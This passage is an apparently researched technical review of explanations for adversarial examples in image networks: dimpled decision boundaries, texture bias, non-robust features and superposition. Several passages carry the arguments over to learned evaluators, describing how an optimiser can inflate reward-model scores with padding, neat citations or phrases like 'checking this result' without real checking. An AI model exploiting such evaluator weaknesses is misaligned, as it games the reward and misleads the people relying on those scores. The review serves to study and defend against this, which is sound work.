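Another weakness is that the subspace is supposed to describe the manifold near the image but is calculated at the reconstruction. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 for digits, 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet. This is 26 times the distance to an adversarial example on CIFAR-10 and 260 times on ImageNet. The method therefore assumes that the manifold keeps nearly the same orientation over distances far larger than the perturbations. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues object more generally in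 *Persistent Classification* (2024) that a generative model of the manifold also needs data, so it has the same difficulties with high dimensions as the methods it replaces.

### Whether the boundary really clings

Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary while a 50-layer network trained. The distance started small, fell quickly over the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. They interpreted this as the boundary first clinging to the image manifold and then forming dimples.

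An earlier, independent study, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020), found a somewhat different curve. It estimated the distance from the images to the decision boundary after every epoch for several networks and datasets. The boundary was very close to the images before training, jumped away during the first epoch and then moved steadily back. It was still moving closer late in training, when accuracy barely changed. With adversarial training, the initial jump was similar, but the boundary no longer moved most of the way back.

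This supports the claim that ordinary training brings the boundary closer, which we would not expect from leftover weights alone. Mickisch and colleagues also doubted that overfitting was the cause, because the distance shrank while test error was still falling. But they found no separate dimpling phase, and the initial jump outwards isn't part of the dimpled manifold model. An average distance can't show whether the boundary follows the manifold between images.

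In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined the shape of the decision boundary more directly. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest change that reached the boundary, then the shortest one perpendicular to that, and so on for 50 directions. For an ordinary network, even the fiftieth change was hard to see. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, including in random directions between the 50. This is evidence that the boundary forms broad surfaces close to the image rather than isolated pockets.

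Fifty directions are also more than the simple sketch can explain. A flat sheet is close in only one direction, because every direction perpendicular to that one runs parallel to the sheet. Shamir and colleagues allow for a separate sheet between each pair of classes, but a CIFAR-10 image has only nine other classes, so flat sheets would account for at most nine of the 50 directions. The real surfaces must therefore curve or fold in ways that a drawing in two or three dimensions can't show.

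Two-dimensional plots can also hide dimples in a decision boundary. *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (2022) plots a cat-and-dog classifier using the two main components of the data, and the boundary looks almost straight by the end of training. This plot leaves out nearly all the directions in which dimples would form. Paiton and colleagues warn that projections distort distances and can put very different inputs at the same point, so they use cross-sections of the input space instead.

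Paiton and colleagues' measurements of curvature are harder to reconcile with the dimpled manifold model. Deeper dimples should have sharper bends, unless they also become much wider, but adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter. It also changed which classes lay nearby, giving a more even mix for eight of the ten classes. Shamir and colleagues expected the boundary to change little except in depth.

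Bell and colleagues describe high curvature or sharp corners as essential to the dimpled model. That seems unfair to the original version, in which an ordinary network's dimples are shallow and gentle. Their experiments raise a different problem for the model. They measured how much random noise could be added to a digit or photograph before more than 30% of its noisy copies changed label. For large networks, adversarial examples tolerated much less noise than natural images. In the sketch, a cat displaced by 0.02 is as far from the boundary as it was at the start, so it should be about as stable as the original. Attacks tend to stop soon after they cross the boundary, which could explain some of the gap.

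Shamir and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these criticisms. They list the transfer of adversarial examples between networks as the model's main open problem, and hope that the shared shape of the manifold will help to explain it. In later theorems, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi derive steep perpendicular gradients from untrained weights, without needing a clinging phase.

### What would remove the dimples

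If Shamir and colleagues are right, adversarial training increases the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but the network still labels everything far above the sheet a "cat" and everything far below it a "dog". To remove the dimples, a network would have to ignore height and label each input by the nearest point on the manifold, which would turn the sheet back into a wall. Shamir and colleagues think human vision does something like this and consider it the most promising defence, but nobody can yet describe the manifold precisely enough to build it.

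There is some evidence that the best adversarial training does more than deepen dimples. Salvatore and colleagues found that the inputs an ordinary network confidently assigns to one CIFAR-10 class fill nearly all 3,072 dimensions of the input space. Deeper dimples alone would have left that figure nearly unchanged, but it was only about 250 for the most robust of the 18 networks they compared. The comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because they counted only inputs classified with over 90% confidence, and robust networks are typically just 60–70% confident even on real images. By the same measure, natural images of one class fill about 10 dimensions. They argue that robustness requires closing the gap between the network's figure and that of natural images.

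The prediction for learned evaluators is inferred from the model. Suppose the score in the sketch measures answer quality, with good answers at 4 and bad ones at −4. An optimiser that moves any answer up by 1 gains 400 points. If adversarial training makes the dimples three times as deep and leaves ordinary scores unchanged, the slope falls from 400 to 133, and so does the gain from the same move. The nearest adversarial input is further away, but an optimiser with no limit on the size of its changes can still reach it.

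Ignoring height would remove that gain. But, as with the untrained traits in the off-manifold account, the evaluator couldn't learn from ordinary answers to penalise harmful strangeness, because those answers all lie at the same height.

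## Texture bias

The geometric accounts describe where the decision boundary lies and how steeply the scores change around it. Networks may also be vulnerable because they rely on the wrong parts of the picture. If a network recognises an elephant by its wrinkled skin and mostly ignores its outline, an attacker can fool it by altering only the wrinkles, and people may not notice the change.

### The cue-conflict experiment

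Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which cues convolutional networks (CNNs) use. They used style transfer, in which a program repaints one image with the textures of another, to make pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and four networks sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories.

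Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, did so 22.1% of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. In a separate test, people still showed a substantial preference for shape when told to go by texture.

A network may need only texture to classify ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that uses patches of 9 by 9 pixels but not their spatial arrangement. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. They also created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the label but the outline usually survives. The patch network's top-five accuracy on these images was only 10.0%, even after training on them. A ResNet-50 trained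 on them favored shape over texture 81% of the time.

This ResNet-50 also classified images more accurately than the standard one under noise, low contrast and most other distortions, although it had not been trained on any of them. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 common corruptions such as snow and JPEG compression, training on ordinary and stylised images together cut the error score from 76.7 to 69.3, while training on stylised images alone raised it slightly to 77.3. Geirhos and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations.

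### From texture to adversarial examples

Geirhos and colleagues argued only that rain, snow and other noise disturb texture more easily than shape. Other researchers connected texture bias to adversarial examples, mostly tentatively. Zhang and Zhu found in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) that adversarial training reduces texture bias, and thought this might partly explain why the training works.

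The best argument for a connection between texture bias and adversarial examples is based on contrast. Natural images have most of their contrast in broad areas of light and dark, and much less in fine detail. Suppose the pixels of an elephant's skin alternate between 2 steps above and 2 steps below their average on the 255-step scale, while the elephant as a whole is 60 steps darker than the sky. Changing each pixel by 2 steps can erase the skin pattern, and changing each by 4 can reverse it. Erasing the outline would take 30 steps per pixel, with the elephant brightened and the sky darkened. An attacker limited to 8/255 per pixel can therefore reverse the texture but can't erase the outline.

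But a network can prefer shape without relying on strong, broad contrasts. It might find the outline from thin, faint edges, which are as easy to alter as texture. Some evidence suggests that shape training encourages this. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested networks on photographs stripped of all but the coarsest detail. A shape-trained ResNet-50 kept 56% of its usual accuracy, compared with 63% for a standard one. Blurring was also the only distortion that hurt Geirhos and colleagues' shape-trained network more than the standard one.

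### Do shape-trained networks resist attacks?

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) attacked three ResNet-50s that had not been adversarially trained, using ordinary photographs and two very small perturbation budgets.

| Training images | Accuracy, smaller budget | Accuracy, double that budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.1% | 34.7% |
| Stylised | 39.6% | 25.5% |
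| Both | 53.9% | 38.5% |

The network trained only on stylised images did worst, partly because it was less accurate even without an attack. Geirhos and colleagues measured ordinary accuracies of 76%, 60% and 75% for these three kinds of training. At the smaller attack budget, the networks kept about 68%, 66% and 72% of that accuracy. Utrera and colleagues concluded that training on both kinds of image makes a network less sensitive to attacks, but the gain is small, and the attack was weak enough that a standard network still classified about half the images correctly.

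*Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019) examines universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images. Shape-biased networks were still vulnerable to them, but the attacks exploited different features.

Gavrikov and Keuper made the broadest comparison, using 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Among the networks without adversarial training, those that relied more on shape were not generally more robust to adversarial examples. The most robust networks had all been adversarially trained, and they classified images by shape about as often as by texture.

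### Do adversarially trained networks prefer shape?

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, found that adversarial training raised ResNet-50's share of shape decisions on cue-conflict images from 22% to 70%, with similar shifts in two older networks. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.35% to 36.1%. Tests without style transfer also suggested a shift from texture to shape. On photographs cut into squares and shuffled, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 got 34% right and the standard one 58%. On silhouettes, the adversarially trained network got 22% right and the standard one 4%.

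But adversarial training did not make networks resistant to common corruptions, a benefit Geirhos and colleagues had attributed to shape. On corrupted versions of photographs that both ResNet-50s could label, the network with standard training was 56.9% accurate and the adversarially trained one was 48.8% accurate. Two networks can therefore both prefer shape while one resists attacks and the other resists distortions, so the preference can't produce either kind of robustness on its own.

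Chen and colleagues looked inside the networks for another mechanism. In AlexNet and GoogLeNet, adversarial training made the filters much smoother, which would stop pixel-level noise from passing through. But by their measure, ResNet-50's filters became slightly less smooth on average, even though its bias toward shape increased the most. Individual units in the adversarially trained networks mostly detected simple, low-level patterns and had no strong bias toward shape or texture.

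### Frequency channels

Since texture and shape are hard to separate, some researchers measure the scale of detail that a network uses. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image, so broad patches have low frequencies and fine detail has high ones. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues added noise to photographs in one frequency band at a time and recorded how much it took to reduce accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in some band is enough, the viewer depends on that band.

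The 14 people tested depended on a band of frequencies one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The 76 networks depended on bands 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise too coarse or too fine to affect people still disrupted the networks.

Three properties of a network's band (its width, its centre and its sensitivity to noise) accounted for 51% of the variation in shape preference. Among adversarially trained networks, they also accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness. The more robust networks had wider bands, the opposite of what one would expect if human-like vision made networks robust, and the widest band belonged to an adversarially trained network. Subramanian and colleagues still thought that narrower bands might make networks more robust, but left open whether the relationship was causal.

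Shao, Ren and colleagues tested this directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026). They began with networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, which makes them harder to attack. The more robust networks relied more on the human band, with a rank correlation of 0.98. They then trained new networks on data in which 30% or 50% of the images had their structure scrambled outside a chosen band.

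Steering networks towards the human band made them use it more, but also made them easier to attack. Steering them towards low frequencies made them only slightly more robust, even though it changed their frequency use far more than imitating the brain had. Steering them towards both made them less robust than no steering. Shao and colleagues concluded that the change in frequency use is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations. The shape preference of adversarially trained networks could likewise be a by-product.

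### Whether texture bias exists

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They point out that the borrowed "textures" also contain colours and pieces of outline, and fill the background as well as the object. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons of each object's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

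Their own experiment removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps edges. The table shows the share of ordinary accuracy that remained after each change. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

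| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy when images were shuffled on the finer grid. Shuffling preserves the texture within each piece, so a network that recognised only texture should have done well. Burgert and colleagues concluded that networks like the ResNet-50 rely mainly on local shape, such as the contours of small parts. They acknowledge that their filters reduce a cue without eliminating it. By their measures, the smoothed images kept about half of their fine texture, so the 80% figure probably understates how much the network depends on it.

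Two other papers question the cue-conflict score. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that erasing the borrowed texture from the background raises a standard network's shape score about as much as training on stylised images does. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, with all their labels available, standard networks gave the shape's label to only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture's label to 21%. The usual score is a ratio of the two, so it is a poor measure of how well a network recognises either.

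Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that shows shape and texture in separate images. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. Adversarial training did not significantly change the preference on the new test. This result conflicts with Chen and colleagues' results on silhouettes and shuffled photographs, so it is unclear how far adversarial training moves networks towards shape.

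The dispute matters less for adversarial examples than it may seem, because local contours can be as faint as texture, and an attacker can alter them just as easily.

Models that learn from images and text together are now much closer to people on these tests. CLIP nearly matched people in every column of Burgert and colleagues' table. Kim and colleagues found a clear shape preference in all three versions of OpenCLIP they tested, whereas the old test showed that preference in only one. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training of an image classifier.

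Image generators can also act as classifiers, by testing which label best fits a picture. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports shape shares of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti on cue-conflict images. These scores measure how often a model follows shape when shape and texture conflict, but not how small a pixel change would alter its answer.

### Making the cue useless

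Texture bias may contribute to adversarial vulnerability, but something else must explain most of it. If texture were the whole cause, training on data where it doesn't predict the label should remove the vulnerability without adversarial training. Training on Stylized-ImageNet, which comes close to meeting that condition, produced a strong preference for shape but almost no protection against even a weak attack. One could object that the network still went by texture in about a fifth of its cue-conflict decisions, and that paintings have sharp edges of their own. But Shao and colleagues steered networks towards coarse detail, and those networks also gained only a little robustness.

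These studies are about images, so they apply to text only by analogy. For an evaluator that grades written answers, the misleading cues could be length, formatting or a confident tone. How strongly real reward models favour such cues has to be measured separately. A person can easily see extra length, unlike an altered pixel, but an optimiser can still exploit it.

Suppose an evaluator adds one point per 100 words because longer answers were usually better in its training data. An optimiser can then gain 20 points by adding 2,000 words of padding. To prevent this, the developer could choose training pairs so that the longer answer wins half the time at every level of quality. Length would then not predict which answer is better, and the evaluator should stop rewarding it.

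The evaluator would still have to judge quality from features of the text. If it uses numbered steps and phrases such as "checking this result" as signs of careful reasoning, an optimiser can add those without doing any checking.

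## Non-robust features

Networks rely on an elephant's wrinkled skin more than people do, but people can still see it. Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks also use patterns that people don't notice at all. These patterns predict the label on new images as well as training images, so using them makes a network more accurate. But a small change to the image can reverse them, which gives the network real evidence for the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. In their account, adversarial examples come partly from the data, whereas the geometric accounts attribute them to how a network behaves where data are scarce.

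### Useful and robustly useful features

A feature here is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y$ of 1 and −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst perturbation from a permitted set $\Delta$:

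$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even with $\gamma$ set to zero.

Suppose every cat photograph contains a faint checkerboard that raises half of its 3,072 colour values by 0.02 and lowers the other half by the same amount. Every dog photograph contains the reverse pattern. Each value also varies independently by about 0.25, so nobody would see the checkerboard. A network can flip the signs of the lowered half and average all the values. The result is 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, give or take 0.0045, so its sign gives the right label more than 99.99% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can shift this average by 0.031, which is enough to reverse its sign. The average of $y \cdot f(x)$ then falls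 from 0.98 to −0.55.

### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues analyzed a task in which the inputs of the two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier predicts the class from the sign of $x \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the coordinates vary independently, each one gets a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. A coordinate that barely differs between the classes can therefore get a large weight if it varies even less within them.

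Suppose the first coordinate has means of 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the second has means of 0.2 and −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The two are equally informative, but the classifier gives them weights of 2 and 20. It gets only 0.2% of inputs wrong, yet a change of length 0.4 brings a typical input to the decision boundary. Ignoring the second coordinate would raise that distance to 2 but also raise the error rate to 2.3%.

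Ilyas and colleagues proved that the vulnerability in this model comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker's budget limits Euclidean length, whereas the classifier responds to a change in proportion to how unusual it is for the data. Training against perturbations blends the two. It learns the correct means but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

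where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ grows with the perturbation budget. If $1/\lambda$ is 0.1, the weights in the example become 1.68 and 1.46. The typical distance to the boundary rises from 0.4 to 1.64, and the error rate rises from 0.2% to 1.5%.

Gaussian models can be misleading, though. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a Gaussian task in which a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even when an attacker perturbs the training data so strongly that almost all of it is effectively mislabelled, but nothing similar happens on CIFAR-10.

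### A dataset of robust features

To test their account on real images, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. Spread evenly over an image, a perturbation of that length changes each color value by about two steps on the 255-step scale. They treated the values in the network's last hidden layer as its features because the network computes its answer from them.

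For each training image, they picked another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent until the adversarially trained network produced nearly the same last-layer values for both. They gave the altered image the first image's label. Since the starting image was unrelated to that label, only the features of the adversarially trained network should predict labels in the new dataset. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each dataset, without adversarial training, and tested them on the original test images.

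| Training | Unaltered images | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original dataset | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original dataset | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust-feature dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network partly robust. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) treats this as evidence that adversarial examples are not caused entirely by batch normalisation, network design or the optimiser, since these stayed the same.

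However, the robustness is modest. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks. Accuracy was 18.9% for perturbations of length 0.5, close to the original figure, but only 12.4% in one comparison at 4/255 in $L_\infty$. They concluded that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability.

### Training on the wrong labels

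The better-known experiment tests whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, perturbed the image by up to 0.5 until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it as the target, so that what a person sees as a bird might be labeled "cat". A new network trained on these images learned to classify ordinary ones.

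In one version they chose the targets at random. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every cat "deer". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of animal photographs in nine groups, with a budget of 3.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
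| Perturbed, next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The next-class result is more surprising because beaks and wings now predict the label "cat", so a network that relied on them would misclassify ordinary birds.

The random-target result is weaker evidence, since an attack can also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class. Goh (2019) measured this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training linear classifiers on only ten robust features. With random targets, a classifier got 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images right, so robust features explain part of the original result. With next-class targets it got 6.8%, worse than guessing, so Goh found no sign of leakage there.

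Engstrom and colleagues concluded that standard attacks reverse features that help with classification, since the new network would have learned nothing useful from quirks of another network. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reaches a similar view from the geometry of decision boundaries. The smallest perturbations for different images share a few common directions, which suggests that networks mainly rely on simple, brittle features.

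This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks can learn the same predictive patterns from separate samples of similar data, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns fools both. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images, measured by their accuracy on ordinary images, were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally instead.

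### Features or bugs?

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not all adversarial examples work this way. He attacked one ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, while keeping ten others on the correct answer. Write $f$ for the attacked network, $f_i$ for the others, $y$ for the true label and $t$ for the target. The attack looks for a nearby image $x'$ that minimises

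$$L(f, x', t) + \operatorname{average}_i \, L(f_i, x', y).$$

He then tested whether the perturbations also fooled a newly trained network, and repeated the next-class experiment with them. Each perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 2.5.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | Accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
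| Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

When trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned the labels much as a person would have, giving 70.8% of ordinary images the label of the next class.

The 2.8% may overstate the contrast because the second term in the formula rewards changes that make the true class more obvious to the other ten networks. A perturbed bird may therefore contain extra evidence that it is a bird while its label reads "cat", which would teach the new network to associate bird features with cats. The transfer result is harder to explain away, because a small change that fooled one network almost every time almost never fooled another of the same design. The change must have depended on peculiarities of the first network.

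Nakkiran also built a task without any non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, where black is −1 and white is 1. But after a ResNet-18 had fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training images, changes of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's view that fitting a few odd examples can ruin a decision boundary.

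Engstrom and colleagues accepted both findings. They had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the bugs would not be enough. They also noted that perturbations that hardly transfer and that models learn nothing from are to be expected if shared features cause transfer.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and had it label all 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. He also had a network trained on handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an "8". A second network trained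 only on the clothing with these labels correctly classified 91.0% of real digits.

These results show that a network can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial perturbation, but they leave open whether the perturbations in the original experiment contained useful features. Engstrom and colleagues replied that features must be passing between the networks, since the experiment also works when the networks have different designs, and that the new network could not do well on ordinary images if those features were useless there. They added that the attacked network also agrees with the labels on Nakkiran's images, yet a new network trained on those images learns nothing useful. Distillation also doesn't explain transfer between networks that never trained on each other's outputs.

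The definition of a non-robust feature remains a weak point. Nakkiran called it vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can define another that agrees with it on all natural images but is easy to reverse. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs a related example by adding a useless, fragile signal to a useful, robust one. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition allows such features but argued that the next-class experiment rules them out as an explanation of their results. With such features, the attack would reverse only the useless signal, and the new network would learn to associate the robust one with the wrong class.

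### Other ways of training

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels. Using datasets built like the robust and control datasets above, they trained networks to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's learned features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on original images.

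On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that this ratio was at least 0.79 for robust features with every method they used, but fell as low as 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a small-image version of ImageNet, robust features scored 0.88 under ordinary training with labels and 0.86 under noise removal, while non-robust features scored 0.65 and 0.14. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. The robust dataset did no better on their other test, in which a network trained on it to match altered copies had an accuracy of 0.23% under attack.

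This narrows the original claim without refuting it. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's usefulness by how well it predicts the label. A faint pattern that makes up a tiny part of the picture may predict the label well, even though a model trained without labels gains little from learning it.

Adversarial examples transferred easily between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Two networks trained on the same dataset therefore do not necessarily share the same weaknesses.

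### Why a perturbation can teach

A linear classifier shows how faint perturbations can contain so much information. Suppose its weights are a sum of its $N$ training images, each multiplied by its label: $w = \sum_n y_n x_n$. The best perturbation of length $\epsilon$ towards a target label $t_n$ (1 or −1) is $\epsilon\, t_n w / \|w\|$, so each perturbation is a faint summary of the whole training set. Now train a second classifier in the same way on the perturbed images and their target labels. Since $t_n^2 = 1$, its weights are

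$$w' = \sum_n t_n \Big(x_n + \epsilon\, t_n \frac{w}{\|w\|}\Big) = \sum_n t_n x_n + N \epsilon \frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

With random targets, the images in the first sum mostly cancel, so the sum's length grows like $\sqrt{N}$. The second term is a scaled copy of the original classifier, and its length grows like $N$. For 50,000 images of length 14 and a budget of 0.5, the two lengths are about 3,100 and 25,000, so the new classifier is nearly the same as the original.

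*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and nearly perpendicular training images. The result covers perturbations of only a few pixels, as well as perturbations added to pure noise, from which a network can learn to classify natural images without having seen one. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) dropped the condition on the images but requires the hidden layer's width to grow at least with the square of the input dimension. That square is over nine million for CIFAR-10, although about 100 hidden units were enough in the paper's experiments on Gaussian data.

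These theorems fit the explanation of transfer, because a perturbation that summarises the training data should also affect other networks that learned from similar data. They don't show which features are responsible. The copied classifier in the linear example includes its robust features too, and Kumano and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the features in the perturbations are robust. The calculation also works best with random targets, for which Goh found leakage. If every label is the opposite of the true one, the first sum no longer cancels and counteracts the copy. The earlier paper handles that case only by assuming that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features.

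### Accuracy as the objective

If non-robust features cause most adversarial examples, more data, more compute or a larger network may not help as long as the objective is accuracy. All three make it easier to find predictive patterns, including ones people can't see. These changes could still remove bugs like those in the black and white images.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robustness requires a human prior, an assumption built into training about which features should count. Adversarial training supplies one by penalising features that a change within the budget can reverse. This may lower accuracy, because some of those features contain information that the robust ones lack. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.25% to 90.83%. They also describe a task without this trade-off, where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists and adversarial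 training finds it but ordinary training does not.

None of these papers tests evaluators trained on human ratings, but the argument about accuracy seems to carry over. Suppose 90% of good answers in the training data have neatly formatted citations, compared with 30% of bad ones. An accurate evaluator should multiply the odds that an answer is good by 3 if it has such citations and divide them by 7 if it doesn't. An optimiser can therefore multiply a bad answer's odds by 21 by adding citations, even if the sources are irrelevant. More ratings of ordinary answers would only make the estimate of 21 more precise.

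An evaluator that ignored the citations would be less accurate on ordinary answers, where citations are real evidence of quality. As with length, a developer could choose training answers so that formatting no longer predicts quality, but would first have to decide that formatting shouldn't count.

The ratings used to train an evaluator can also be wrong, a problem the image experiments avoid because a photograph labelled "cat" does show a cat. Engstrom and colleagues remark that one could view ordinary training as distilling features from the people who labelled the data. If raters give higher ratings to confident answers, even mistaken ones, an evaluator that predicts those ratings perfectly will do the same. Adversarial training on the same ratings would not correct this.

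A developer might use a second evaluator to check the first. If both were trained on the same ratings with the same objective, they probably share many non-robust features, and an answer that exploits these would fool both. Li and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators with different training objectives might share fewer. A second evaluator should be more useful against adversarial inputs like Nakkiran's, which exploit the quirks of a single network rather than shared features.

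## Superposition of features

The superposition explanation, which is newer than the theory of non-robust features, concerns how a network stores patterns rather than which patterns it learns. A layer may have to represent far more properties of an image than it has units, so the codes for those properties overlap. An attacker can use the overlap to make the network respond to something that isn't in the image.

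### Interference

A layer's output is a list of numbers, one per unit, so it is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that each property the network recognises, such as fur, has its own direction in this space. They call such a property a feature. The further the point lies along a feature's direction, the more active the feature is. (This is narrower than Ilyas and colleagues' use of the word.)

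Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 50 dimensions has room for only 50 perpendicular directions, so if a layer of that size represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026) that having more features than dimensions is common. A ResNet-18, for example, computes its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a layer of 512 dimensions. Superposition works because features are sparse, meaning most are absent from most images.

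Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and let $a_i$ be how active the feature is. To read feature $j$, the network measures how far the layer's output lies along $v_j$, which gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The first term is the correct value. The sum is interference from the other features.

Suppose a layer spreads 100 features as evenly as possible over 50 dimensions. The typical overlap $v_i \cdot v_j$ is then about 0.1 in size, positive for some pairs and negative for others. If an ordinary image has three features active at strength 1, they shift the reading of an absent feature by about 0.3 at most, and the network can learn to ignore readings below 0.3. An attacker changes all 99 other features by 0.1, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering those with a negative one. Each change adds only 0.01 to the reading, but together they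 add 0.99, almost as much as if the absent feature were fully active. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the reading by 0.1.

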